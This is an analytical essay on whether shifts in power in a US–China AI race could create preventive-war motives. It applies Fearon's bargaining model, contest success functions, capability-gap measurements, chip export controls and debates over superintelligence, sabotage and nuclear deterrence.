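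The result depends a lot on how shifts in power are measured. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a simpler test. It covers pairs of neighbouring or powerful states from 1816 to 2010, and tests whether a year-to-year shift in their shares of world military, economic and demographic resources makes a military dispute more likely in the year before the shift. It does, but the effect is too small to matter in practice. The typical one-year shift was only about 5%, and the test uses the shifts that actually happened, which leaders may not have foreseen. It also doesn't record which side began the dispute. Levy adds that indices of this kind miss sudden changes such as a new railway, a reformed army or a nuclear programme, all of which have given states a preventive motive.

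Other work casts doubt on whether the moment of overtaking is special. In the model in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow, 1992), a shift has the same effect on the rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's capabilities. A rising state may fight in this model if it tolerates risk well, dislikes the existing order and expects to lose little in a war. Kim and Morrow also argue that no state begins a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, shifts in power start small wars, which become large ones when allies and other great powers join in. *Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) found that power transitions are remarkably rare and found little support for Organski's theory.

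Weak states sometimes attack strong ones for reasons unrelated to the future. In Lebow's data on wars since 1648, declining and weak powers attack great powers fairly often and nearly always lose. Sweden attacked Russia in 1707, and the Ottoman Empire did so in the nineteenth century. Lebow attributes these wars mainly to revenge for lost territory and standing. These states had already declined, so counting them with states that expected to decline would overstate how often weak states fight preventive wars.

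### Why most declining powers do not attack

In *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) identified eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell at least one place in the ranking by share of world economic output and stayed there for five years or more. In eleven to fifteen of these cases, depending on how strictly one judges, the declining state retrenched, meaning that it reduced its commitments abroad to fit its smaller means. In one to four cases, war broke out around the time the rank changed.

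The declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Their military spending grew by 2.2% over five years, compared with 8.4% for great powers that were not declining. Those in steep decline signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average. Six of the fifteen that retrenched later regained their old rank, while none of the declining powers that did not retrench did so. Parent said in an interview with the University of Notre Dame that "decline is one of the biggest causes of peace", because states knew they were weakening and a war would end badly.

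MacDonald and Parent also found that states retrenched more the faster they fell. This seems to contradict the bargaining model, in which large, rapid shifts are the most dangerous. Timing may explain the difference. A state that has just dropped in economic rank has already suffered much of its decline and may have little chance of winning a war. The preventive motive is strongest earlier, when the state is still strong enough to fight and sees the loss coming. Economic rank is a poor guide to when that is. By Lee's reckoning, Japan in 1941 and Austria-Hungary in 1914 attacked rivals that had been ahead since the start of the period, so neither was overtaken during it.

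The choice of cases affects the answer even more. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen occasions in five centuries on which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them (75%) ended in war, compared with 6 to 22% for MacDonald and Parent. A list of famous rivalries will contain many that became famous because they led to war, whereas MacDonald and Parent's rule also includes quiet changes of rank. They also looked for wars close to the change, while some of Lee's cases run for more than thirty years. Given long enough, most pairs of great powers in that era fought each other.

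Better rules for choosing cases also can't fully make up for missing records. Wars leave a record, but a government that considers a preventive attack and decides against it may leave only a few memoranda, or nothing. The known examples come from countries with open archives or public arguments. Britain and France decided not to use force when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936, and American officials debated a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994. Without a count of such decisions, nobody can say how often the preventive motive leads to war, even if it was present in most past wars.

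Some shifts in power never appear in the data because the fear of attack prevented them. A state that expects its neighbour to bomb a weapons programme may never begin one, and it will then look like a state that was not rising. The evidence on motives is also biased, because leaders who start wars like to say afterwards that a worsening position forced them to. Moltke's remark in 1912 and Nagano's answer to the emperor are valuable partly because both men were speaking in private, before the wars began.

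## What has to be falling for an AI actor to count as declining?

An AI race has no measure of decline as convenient as the ship counts available to Japanese planners in 1941. A laggard can stay six months behind the leader for years, and whether it is declining then depends on how a gap in AI capability affects its chance of winning a war.

### Lead time, ratio and difference

Suppose the leader has 2 units of capability today, the laggard has 1, and both double every six months. In a year they will have 8 and 4. The lead time, which is the time the laggard needs to reach the leader's present level, stays at six months, and the ratio stays at 2 to 1. But the difference grows from 1 unit to 4.

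To find out whether this laggard is declining, one needs a rule that turns capability into win probability. Economists call such a rule a contest success function, and Jack Hirshleifer compared the two main kinds in *Conflict and Rent-Seeking Success Functions* (1989). If x is the laggard's capability and y is the leader's, the laggard's win probability p is:

Ratio form: p = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

Difference form: p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

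The constants m and k determine how much an advantage matters. With both set to 1, the results are:

| | Today | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Laggard's capability | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Laggard's win probability, ratio form | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Laggard's win probability, difference form | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Under the ratio form, the laggard is weak but not declining, whereas under the difference form it will lose nearly all its chance of winning within a year. In Fearon's model, with the same discount factor and cost of war as before and a period of one year, the laggard has no reason to attack under the ratio form. It does under the difference form, because war now is worth 2.2 to it and the best possible peace is worth 1.

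A higher m makes the laggard weaker but doesn't make it decline. With m = 2, its chance is 0.20 both today and in a year. If k is lower, the laggard declines more slowly, but its chance still approaches zero. With k = 0.1, its chance falls only from 0.48 to 0.40 in the first year.

Hirshleifer thought the difference form fitted military experience better, because extra force helps most when the two sides are evenly matched. He also objected that the ratio form rules out peace between unarmed rivals, since either could be sure of winning everything with a single soldier. But he was thinking of resources that each side commits to a fight. It is unclear which form suits AI, and no war between two advanced AI powers has tested either. If AI works like extra staff, doubling the number of automated hackers on both sides may leave the balance between attack and defence unchanged, as in the ratio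 form. If greater capability produces weapons the other side cannot counter, the difference form may fit better.

The choice between comparing capabilities by ratio and by difference is partly a choice of scale, because a ratio of capabilities becomes a difference when you take logarithms. If an index rises by the same number of points each time capability doubles, two actors whose capabilities stay in a constant ratio will stay a constant number of points apart. A steady gap in index points therefore doesn't show that the difference in underlying capability is steady.

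An AI actor can decline while its lag stays the same, even if only the ratio of capabilities matters. If the doubling time shortens from six months to three, a six-month lag covers two doublings, so the leader has four times the laggard's capability instead of twice. The laggard's chance of winning under the ratio form falls from 0.33 to 0.20, although it is still six months behind. If it sees the change coming, it has a reason to attack in Fearon's model, because it expects 2.8 from war now and at most 2.4 from peace. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time in this way.

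A laggard can shorten its lag in months and still fall further behind in absolute terms. Suppose the doubling time stays at six months but the laggard cuts its lag to four months over the next year. It will then have about 5 units to the leader's 8. Its chance rises from 0.33 to 0.39 under the ratio form but falls from 0.27 to 0.05 under the difference form.

### Is the gap between the United States and China closing?

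The simplest measure is how far the best Chinese model scores below the best American one, and that gap is small and has been closing. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, whose editors wrote that the gap had "effectively closed" and put the American lead at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, using a different comparison, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper.

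SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), an analysis of 447 models, puts the gap in March 2026 at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric. Percentages like these are hard to interpret. On the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145. That 9-point gap is only 6%, but Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5.

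Easy tests also hide differences between strong models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI combines its test results using a statistical model in which an AI's chance of solving a task is a logistic function of its capability minus the task's difficulty. The 460-point gap in capability between the two AIs implies that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. The formula has the same shape as Hirshleifer's difference form, but it gives the chance of solving a task rather than of winning a war.

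Other researchers measure the gap in months. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April 2026, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its tests in advance.

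In cyber capability, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have narrowed their lag behind closed models. An analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. But the remaining gap can be large. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The best earlier open-weight model, also Chinese, had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

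If China's lag held steady at seven or eight months, the gap in capability would still widen as progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, and at that pace the same lag covers almost twice as many index points. A shorter lag would offset only some of this, so one can describe China as catching up in months or as falling behind in index points over the same period.

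### Computing power and the November 2026 chip rule

The United States has a much larger lead in the resources that go into AI. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In a separate analysis, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have also increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole. This suggests that the gap in computing power between them and most Chinese developers is widening, though it doesn't measure the two countries' total shares.

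A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could widen it further. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for such chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop remote access from undermining existing restrictions on chip exports.

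Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The sources also said that Zhipu's next flagship model was late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot's forecast covers only one company and a complete loss of access, and a model that takes twice as long may also be a bigger improvement.

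Even so, the forecast shows a weakness in the figures in months. They measure how long ago the leader was at the laggard's present level. The lead time that matters for a preventive motive is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level, and the two are equal only if the laggard improves as fast as the leader did. In the earlier example, the laggard has 1 unit and the leader has 2. If new restrictions slow the laggard's doubling time to a year, it will need twelve months to reach 2, but an evaluator who tests both sides' models today will still find it six months behind and won't find a twelve-month lag until a year has passed.

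So China could have been the rising side on most published scores through October and still expect to decline from November. Its leaders might also expect to lose ground over the next two years but regain it over the next ten, if the restrictions push China to build a strong chip industry of its own. The laggard in the first section's example is content to copy American work, so its prospects depend on whether it can keep copying, which the new safeguards against distillation could directly affect.

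### AI capability is only one part of power

A country's chance of winning a war also depends on its nuclear forces, its factories and how well its army and economy use AI, each of which has its own trajectory. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, ciw.news' summary of Stanford's index, reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, although Chinese state funds complicate the comparison, and that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats China's open release of AI models as reinforcing its industrial position. China's nuclear arsenal is also growing. The US Department of Defense estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030.

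Whether a country is declining can depend on how much weight AI deserves in measuring its power. Suppose a laggard's share of the two sides' AI capability will fall from 33% to 20%, while its share of their industrial capacity will rise from 50% to 60%. If AI makes up a quarter of power and industry the rest, the laggard's share of total power rises from 46% to 50%. If AI makes up three quarters, its share falls from 38% to 30%. The laggard is declining only if AI's weight is above about 43%. Nobody knows the true weight, which probably changes as AI improves.

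Nuclear weapons may not fit into a weighted average. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, shares Fearon's doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power, partly because a government can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks. Dozens of warheads might survive an attempt. If so, a nuclear-armed laggard could fall very far behind in AI and industry before its ability to deter an attack declined much. It could still lose influence and trade, which matter for the bad peace Fearon describes.

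New AI capability also takes time to become military power. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' argument that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they have much effect. A country with slightly worse models could gain on its rival if its armed forces adopted them sooner. Such delays matter for the preventive motive because they create a period when the rival's AI is clearly better but its forces are not yet much stronger. The laggard's expected decline may then be largest relative to what it has already lost.

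### What rivals cannot see

Most of the figures above compare released models. A company can use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it. If American companies held their best models back for four months and Chinese companies held theirs back for one, an apparent lag of eight months would really be eleven.

Outsiders can also misjudge how much computing power a model took to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability. A foreign government that counted American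 chips would therefore overestimate the computing power behind these models and overlook the algorithms responsible for much of their capability.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published the trend in their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. But as Kaplan points out, this measure leaves out whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories also publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee it.

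Companies have a commercial reason to keep the most useful facts secret. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. A rival would need to know how fast AI speeds up AI research to judge whether it was itself about to decline.

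American AI companies reveal less about their models than some Chinese companies do. Epoch AI's database labels its estimates of training compute "confident" for several DeepSeek models, "speculative" for GPT-5 and "unknown" for many recent Claude models. Anyone can also download and test open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. The United States may therefore know more about Chinese AI than China can learn about American AI without spying, although Delaney expects Chinese spying to be good and American laboratories' security to be poor.

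Hidden capability affects a laggard's motive to attack differently depending on whether it concerns the leader's current level or its trajectory. Suppose the laggard expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.30 to 0.25, which gives it no reason to attack in the model. If it learns that the leader is about to speed up and its own chance will fall to 0.05, it has a reason to attack. If it learns instead that the leader is already far stronger than it thought, and its own chance is only 0.12 today and will fall to 0.05, it still has no reason to attack. Discovering a secret AI system could change the laggard's estimate of the leader's level, its trajectory, or both.

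The two sides may also read the same evidence differently. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and warn that rivals could go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning. One of them might not know that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Such a war would arise from private information, Fearon's other explanation for war, and could happen even if neither side expected to decline.

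### When the shift in power is a rival's own choice

Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's own military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If a rival can see the programme and would rather attack than let it succeed, the government will expect an attack and choose not to start, so there is no shift and no war. In their model, preventive war occurs only if the rival is uncertain whether the investment is under way.

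Suppose, as a simplified example, that a leader can give up 8 to start an AI programme that, if it succeeds, transfers 40 from the laggard to the leader. The laggard can stop the programme by attacking, but each side would then lose 10. If the laggard can see the programme, it will attack, because losing 10 is better than losing 40. The leader knows this, so it does not start the programme.

Now suppose the laggard cannot see whether the leader has started a programme. The laggard would attack if it were sure the leader had started, so the leader would do better to hold back. But if the laggard trusted the leader to hold back, it would not attack, and the leader could safely start. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably. The leader starts with a probability of 25%, which makes the laggard's expected loss from doing nothing equal to its loss from attacking. The laggard attacks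 with a probability of 80%, which leaves the leader a one-in-five chance of gaining 40, just enough to cover the programme's cost of 8. Three quarters of the laggard's attacks hit a leader that has no programme.

Such mistakes are more common when the attacker loses less by attacking. If sabotage would lower the laggard's payoff by only 4, the leader starts just 10% of the time, but the laggard attacks as often as before, so nine attacks in ten are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to strike a state that is not arming. They apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the United States attacked a much weaker country on ambiguous evidence and then found no active nuclear weapons programme.

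The laggard doesn't need perfect intelligence to keep the peace. In the original example, if the laggard would detect a programme at least 64% of the time, the leader does better by holding back, even if the laggard attacks only when it has evidence.

AI companies also expect to make money from their models, which makes them harder to deter. If a successful programme would earn the leader another 40 in profits, the chance of detection has to be at least 80% to deter it. And a threat against a government may not restrain companies that make their own decisions. Delaney says independent private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, though he expects the government to become more involved if attacks begin.

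It is also less clear what a rival would have to detect than it is with a secret nuclear weapons programme, which has a recognisable purpose. The same data centre can serve customers and train a much stronger model. Although large data centres are hard to hide, it is not hard to hide the algorithms that Kaplan credits with most recent progress. Delaney adds that a country could increase its computing power in small steps, none of which would be an obvious reason to attack.

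Much of the investment in AI is public, but what it will produce is uncertain. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and that predicting the effects of a new technology is harder than spying on its development. If so, the laggard has to judge how likely its power is to collapse, and it could not learn that probability from better intelligence about data centres.

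However, openness can make an attack less likely when a rival is unsure whether a dangerous programme exists. Delaney lists policies for people who would rather rely on deterrence than race, including that laboratories not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other countries can see into their projects. Weaker security would also make their models easier to steal or sabotage.

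## Why might a laggard facing a rival near superintelligence be the declining side?

A laggard can improve its AI every month and still be the declining side, if it expects the leader's AI to improve much faster once AI takes over AI research. Several writers argue that China would be in this position if the United States came close to superintelligence first, and that China would then have a reason to sabotage or attack American AI projects while it still could. The same reasoning would apply if the two countries were swapped, or if Russia were the laggard.

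### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The leader's AI becomes good enough to do AI research by itself, and a small lead grows into a large one.
2. The large lead in AI becomes a large lead in economic and military power.
3. The leader's power grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage.
4. No promise the leader made earlier can bind it once it has that advantage.
5. The laggard is therefore in a better position to protect itself now than it will be later.

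The argument depends more on trajectory than on how far behind the laggard is at the start. The leader's advantage widens over time, first in AI and then in power. A decisive strategic advantage is a level, but the leader would reach it only in the future. That future strength is a danger to the laggard today because the leader can't credibly promise not to use it against the laggard.

Suppose AI capability doubles every year on both sides and the laggard is six months behind, with 1 unit when the leader has about 1.4. The leader then automates its research, which makes its progress ten times as fast. Over the next six months, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace and reaches about 45 units. The laggard, still working at the old pace, improves from 1 unit to 1.4, but its share of the two sides' combined capability falls from 41% to 3%. If its win probability falls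 in the same way, it has a strong reason to attack in Fearon's model.

The laggard has now reached the level at which the leader automated its research, so its own progress may speed up too. If the leader's progress levels off at 45 units, the laggard will catch up in another six months, but if the leader keeps up its pace, the laggard will stay 32 times weaker. A laggard that expects to catch up has less to fear, unless the leader could do something irreversible in the meantime.

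### How fast would the lead have to grow?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even a tenfold speed-up in progress would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A smaller speed-up might still let the leader outpace its rivals for years. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this acceleration may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do much of the engineering behind new AI.

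Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They take this assumption from Americans who want to race for superintelligence and don't try to prove it, but argue that anyone who accepts it should also expect the race to be very dangerous. They point out that advantage is relative, so superintelligence can be decisive only if military capability grows faster than other countries can respond. If progress were gradual, other states could build their own systems, and the benefits would spread across borders. The losing side would also see the result coming and have time to steal the technology or attack.

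The speed of the leader's rise therefore affects both how far the laggard falls behind and how much warning it gets. Delaney thinks a rise that takes months to years would be most likely to provoke China. China might not notice a much faster rise in time, and a much slower one might never put the United States far enough ahead.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that the shift would be so sudden. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. He concludes that no single moment would let one country impose its will on the rest.

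This is a good reason to doubt that the laggard's position would collapse suddenly, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would decline at all. Many small steps can add up to a large shift, and in Fearon's model even a slow decline can cause war if it lasts long enough. But a slow decline gives the laggard more time to catch up and both sides more time to bargain.

### Would the lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

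Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage a country could gain from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its adversaries in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that threat too. They suggest AI might make this possible by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by improving missile defence enough to stop any retaliation. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

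Fearon, whose bargaining model helps explain preventive war, doubts that AI would produce a strategic monopoly. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, bombers and mobile launchers at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right without a rehearsal, so the leader would have little basis for estimating the chance of success, however capable the AI that planned the strike. Meanwhile, the rival could add decoys, hide its weapons better or find ways to deliver them without missiles.

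North Korea shows how little a country's general level of power may matter once it has nuclear weapons. It has less than half of South Korea's population, a tiny economy, and thousands fewer warheads than the United States, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. He compares war between countries without nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the two sides bid by accepting risk. A weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake, as a government fighting for its survival probably would.

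In the model, nuclear weapons limit how bad the later peace can get for the laggard. Take the laggard whose win probability is about to fall from 0.30 to 0.05, for which war now was worth 2.5 and the best peace was worth 1. Suppose its nuclear weapons will let it keep a fifth of the prize in every later period, however weak it otherwise becomes. The best peace, in which the leader gives it all of today's prize, is then worth 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so it no longer has a reason to attack. If the leader gives it only a fifth today as well, peace is worth 2 and the laggard still does better to attack.

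So Fearon's case against a strategic monopoly weakens the motive for attack, but by how much depends on what the laggard fears losing. Nuclear weapons protect a country's core territory much better than its claims to disputed land, and Fearon thinks the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might be able to seize marginal territory.

The laggard's leaders may also disagree with Fearon about the technology. Mueller thinks beliefs matter more for stability than the true state of AI, so a government might attack to save a deterrent that was never in danger. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

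Even people who have thought hard about it disagree on how likely a country would be to get a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance above 50%, but a reader who had also looked into it replied that it was below 10%. Governments could disagree just as widely, and a lagging government would be more dangerous if it thought the chance was high.

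### Why would the laggard not trust the leader?

Other countries might be quite happy for a rival to develop superintelligence if they could be sure of sharing the wealth and keeping their independence. Delaney argues in the same post that such a deal would be very attractive compared with risking nuclear war. But there is a commitment problem, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any penalty for breaking the bargain.

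China would also have particular reasons to distrust the United States. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests. Katzke and Futerman add that Americans who favour racing have openly said what they hope to gain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

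However, a leader that could defeat its rival might not want to. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let the leader win, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, the leader might decide that a confrontation would waste resources it could use to grow richer, and it might still lose some cities if a few of its rival's nuclear weapons survived. A laggard that found this convincing would expect to become much weaker, but not necessarily to be treated very badly.

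The laggard could also fear that the leader would lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would threaten other countries' survival as much as a superintelligence under the leader's control. Because the leader would be in danger too, this fear would be a reason to stop the project regardless of relative decline, and even a side that expected to win the race could share it. Promises about how the leader would use its power would not ease this fear.

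### Could the laggard keep up?

A laggard that expects to follow closely behind the leader, like China in Mueller's account, is not declining, no matter how much the leader's AI improves. Delaney thinks China might be able to keep following for a long time if progress is fairly slow, or if it can still steal American models after the leader has automated its research.

Katzke and Futerman point out that the leader gains little by racing if spies can steal its work, because its rivals can then keep pace, but that those rivals may turn to force if they can't steal it. Better security at American laboratories could therefore turn China from a laggard that is keeping up into one that is declining, even if American AI keeps improving at the same rate.

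Stealing a model may not be enough, because the laggard also needs computers to run it on. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. If the leader can run ten times as many copies of an AI researcher, a laggard that steals the model perfectly will have equally good researchers but only a tenth as many. The laggard's level of computing power therefore helps determine its trajectory.

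A laggard might also accept losing the race to superintelligence if it expected to recover later. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, describes competition over AI as a marathon as well as a sprint, and suggests that countries that lose the sprint could still pull ahead if they were even modestly better at withstanding accidents and disruption. The prospect of recovering later would do little to reassure a government that expected the winner to use a brief advantage to overthrow it.

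### Would the laggard's leaders believe any of this?

A government that does not expect superintelligence has no reason to fear that a rival will get it first. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have never experienced it and have little concrete evidence for it. Dismissing it would make them complacent about AI escaping human control, but it would also make a preventive war less likely. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

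Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Most accounts suggest they expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A rival's progress may also look harmless from outside. Another reader of Delaney's post on war expected even superintelligence to appear mostly as a commercial product. Other governments would then see something more like the spread of computers through the armed forces than the invention of nuclear weapons.

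These beliefs could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if it were clear that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself. People who want the United States to race also can't easily assume that China is indifferent to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that the usual argument for racing, that China will otherwise get there first, makes sense only if China takes superintelligence seriously. If it does, they argue, an American race could avoid a serious risk of war in only two ways. The United States would have to hide its progress, which they think is unlikely to work for so large a project, or China would have to be confident enough of winning to leave the United States alone, which would mean a dangerously close race.

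Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to transformative AI, in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is some evidence about what people do once they believe such AI is coming, but little evidence about whether real governments will come to believe it.

Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States developed superintelligence and no other country had anything comparable. He counts China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would attack or sabotage American AI development seriously enough to delay it by at least six months.

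Delaney published these estimates in December 2025, and they are his personal judgements. The 70% concerns what China would expect if the United States alone reached superintelligence. It is not the chance that China will see itself as the declining side, because a China that expected to follow closely would not expect the United States to get there alone. The 60% includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, so it is not a probability of war.

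### What the laggard's level still decides

Even if a laggard is certain of its decline, whether an attack would help depends mainly on what the laggard can do today.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI projects would be relatively easy for rivals to sabotage and hard to protect. Building a large data centre underground, for example, could take three to five times as long. They therefore expect that if a country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it could restrain both sides.

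Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised this idea soon after it appeared. As Mazarr recounts, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, particularly as there is no obvious point at which to attack. And a leader that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to prevent an attack. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which the two sides watched each other with near paranoia.

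A laggard's ability to attack may decline as its rival nears superintelligence. That would give the laggard a reason to attack soon, but only if an attack would work now.

Whether an attack would work depends partly on the laggard's goal. The laggard may be unable to destroy the whole American AI industry, but Delaney counters that computing power is currently very concentrated and relatively easy to damage. A six-month delay might satisfy a laggard that is six months behind, if it could use the time to catch up, but would help much less if it were ten years behind.

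A laggard that attacked would also have to survive the response. No two nuclear powers have fought a major war directly against each other, and Delaney thinks China would reasonably fear escalation, especially if it attacked targets on American soil. Because AI is closely tied to the rest of the economy and to military power, the United States might see an attack as more aggressive than China intended. Katzke and Futerman reply that a laggard might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war, and prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

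A laggard may have less to fear from some kinds of retaliation because its AI is less advanced. Mueller observes that a state losing the AI race might be willing to trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". If the laggard attacked the leader's AI industry and the leader retaliated in kind, the laggard would lose the less valuable industry. The leader might therefore have to threaten something worse, and that threat could be harder to believe. Mueller also points out that an attack that costs very little may be worth trying even if it will probably fail, and that an attacker that expects to remain unidentified is hard to deter. But attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage.

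The laggard's AI capability also affects what options it has besides attack. China can hope to catch up, and in a negotiation it can offer to slow its own AI development. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it has no other way to compete. A country could thus be so weak in AI that it has few alternatives to attack, even though its nuclear forces make it too dangerous to punish severely.

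Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. In support, they cite Burdette and Demelash, as well as Peter Wildeford and Delaney's post *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

Delaney's later estimates are consistent with the title. He gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down if China acted. Multiplying this by his other two figures gives about a 25% chance that threats or attacks would slow AI development by at least six months. A laggard could therefore have a real motive to threaten or attack and still fail to get what it wanted.

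### Could the leader make decline less frightening?

The leader could try to reassure the laggard without giving up its lead. Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint by showing that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it had AI that made this easy. The laggard would still fall behind, but it would have less to fear.

Public pledges would not be enough, for the reasons given in the bargaining model. Patell and Guest argue that it also wouldn't help much for the United States to make a large sacrifice in advance to prove its good intentions, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would be willing to make the same sacrifice. And a sincere government may lose office before the country has the power to dominate its rivals.

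They look instead for measures that would change what the United States could do later, or what it would gain. It could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. In the most ambitious version, the AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government or build a successor AI that lacked the same rule.

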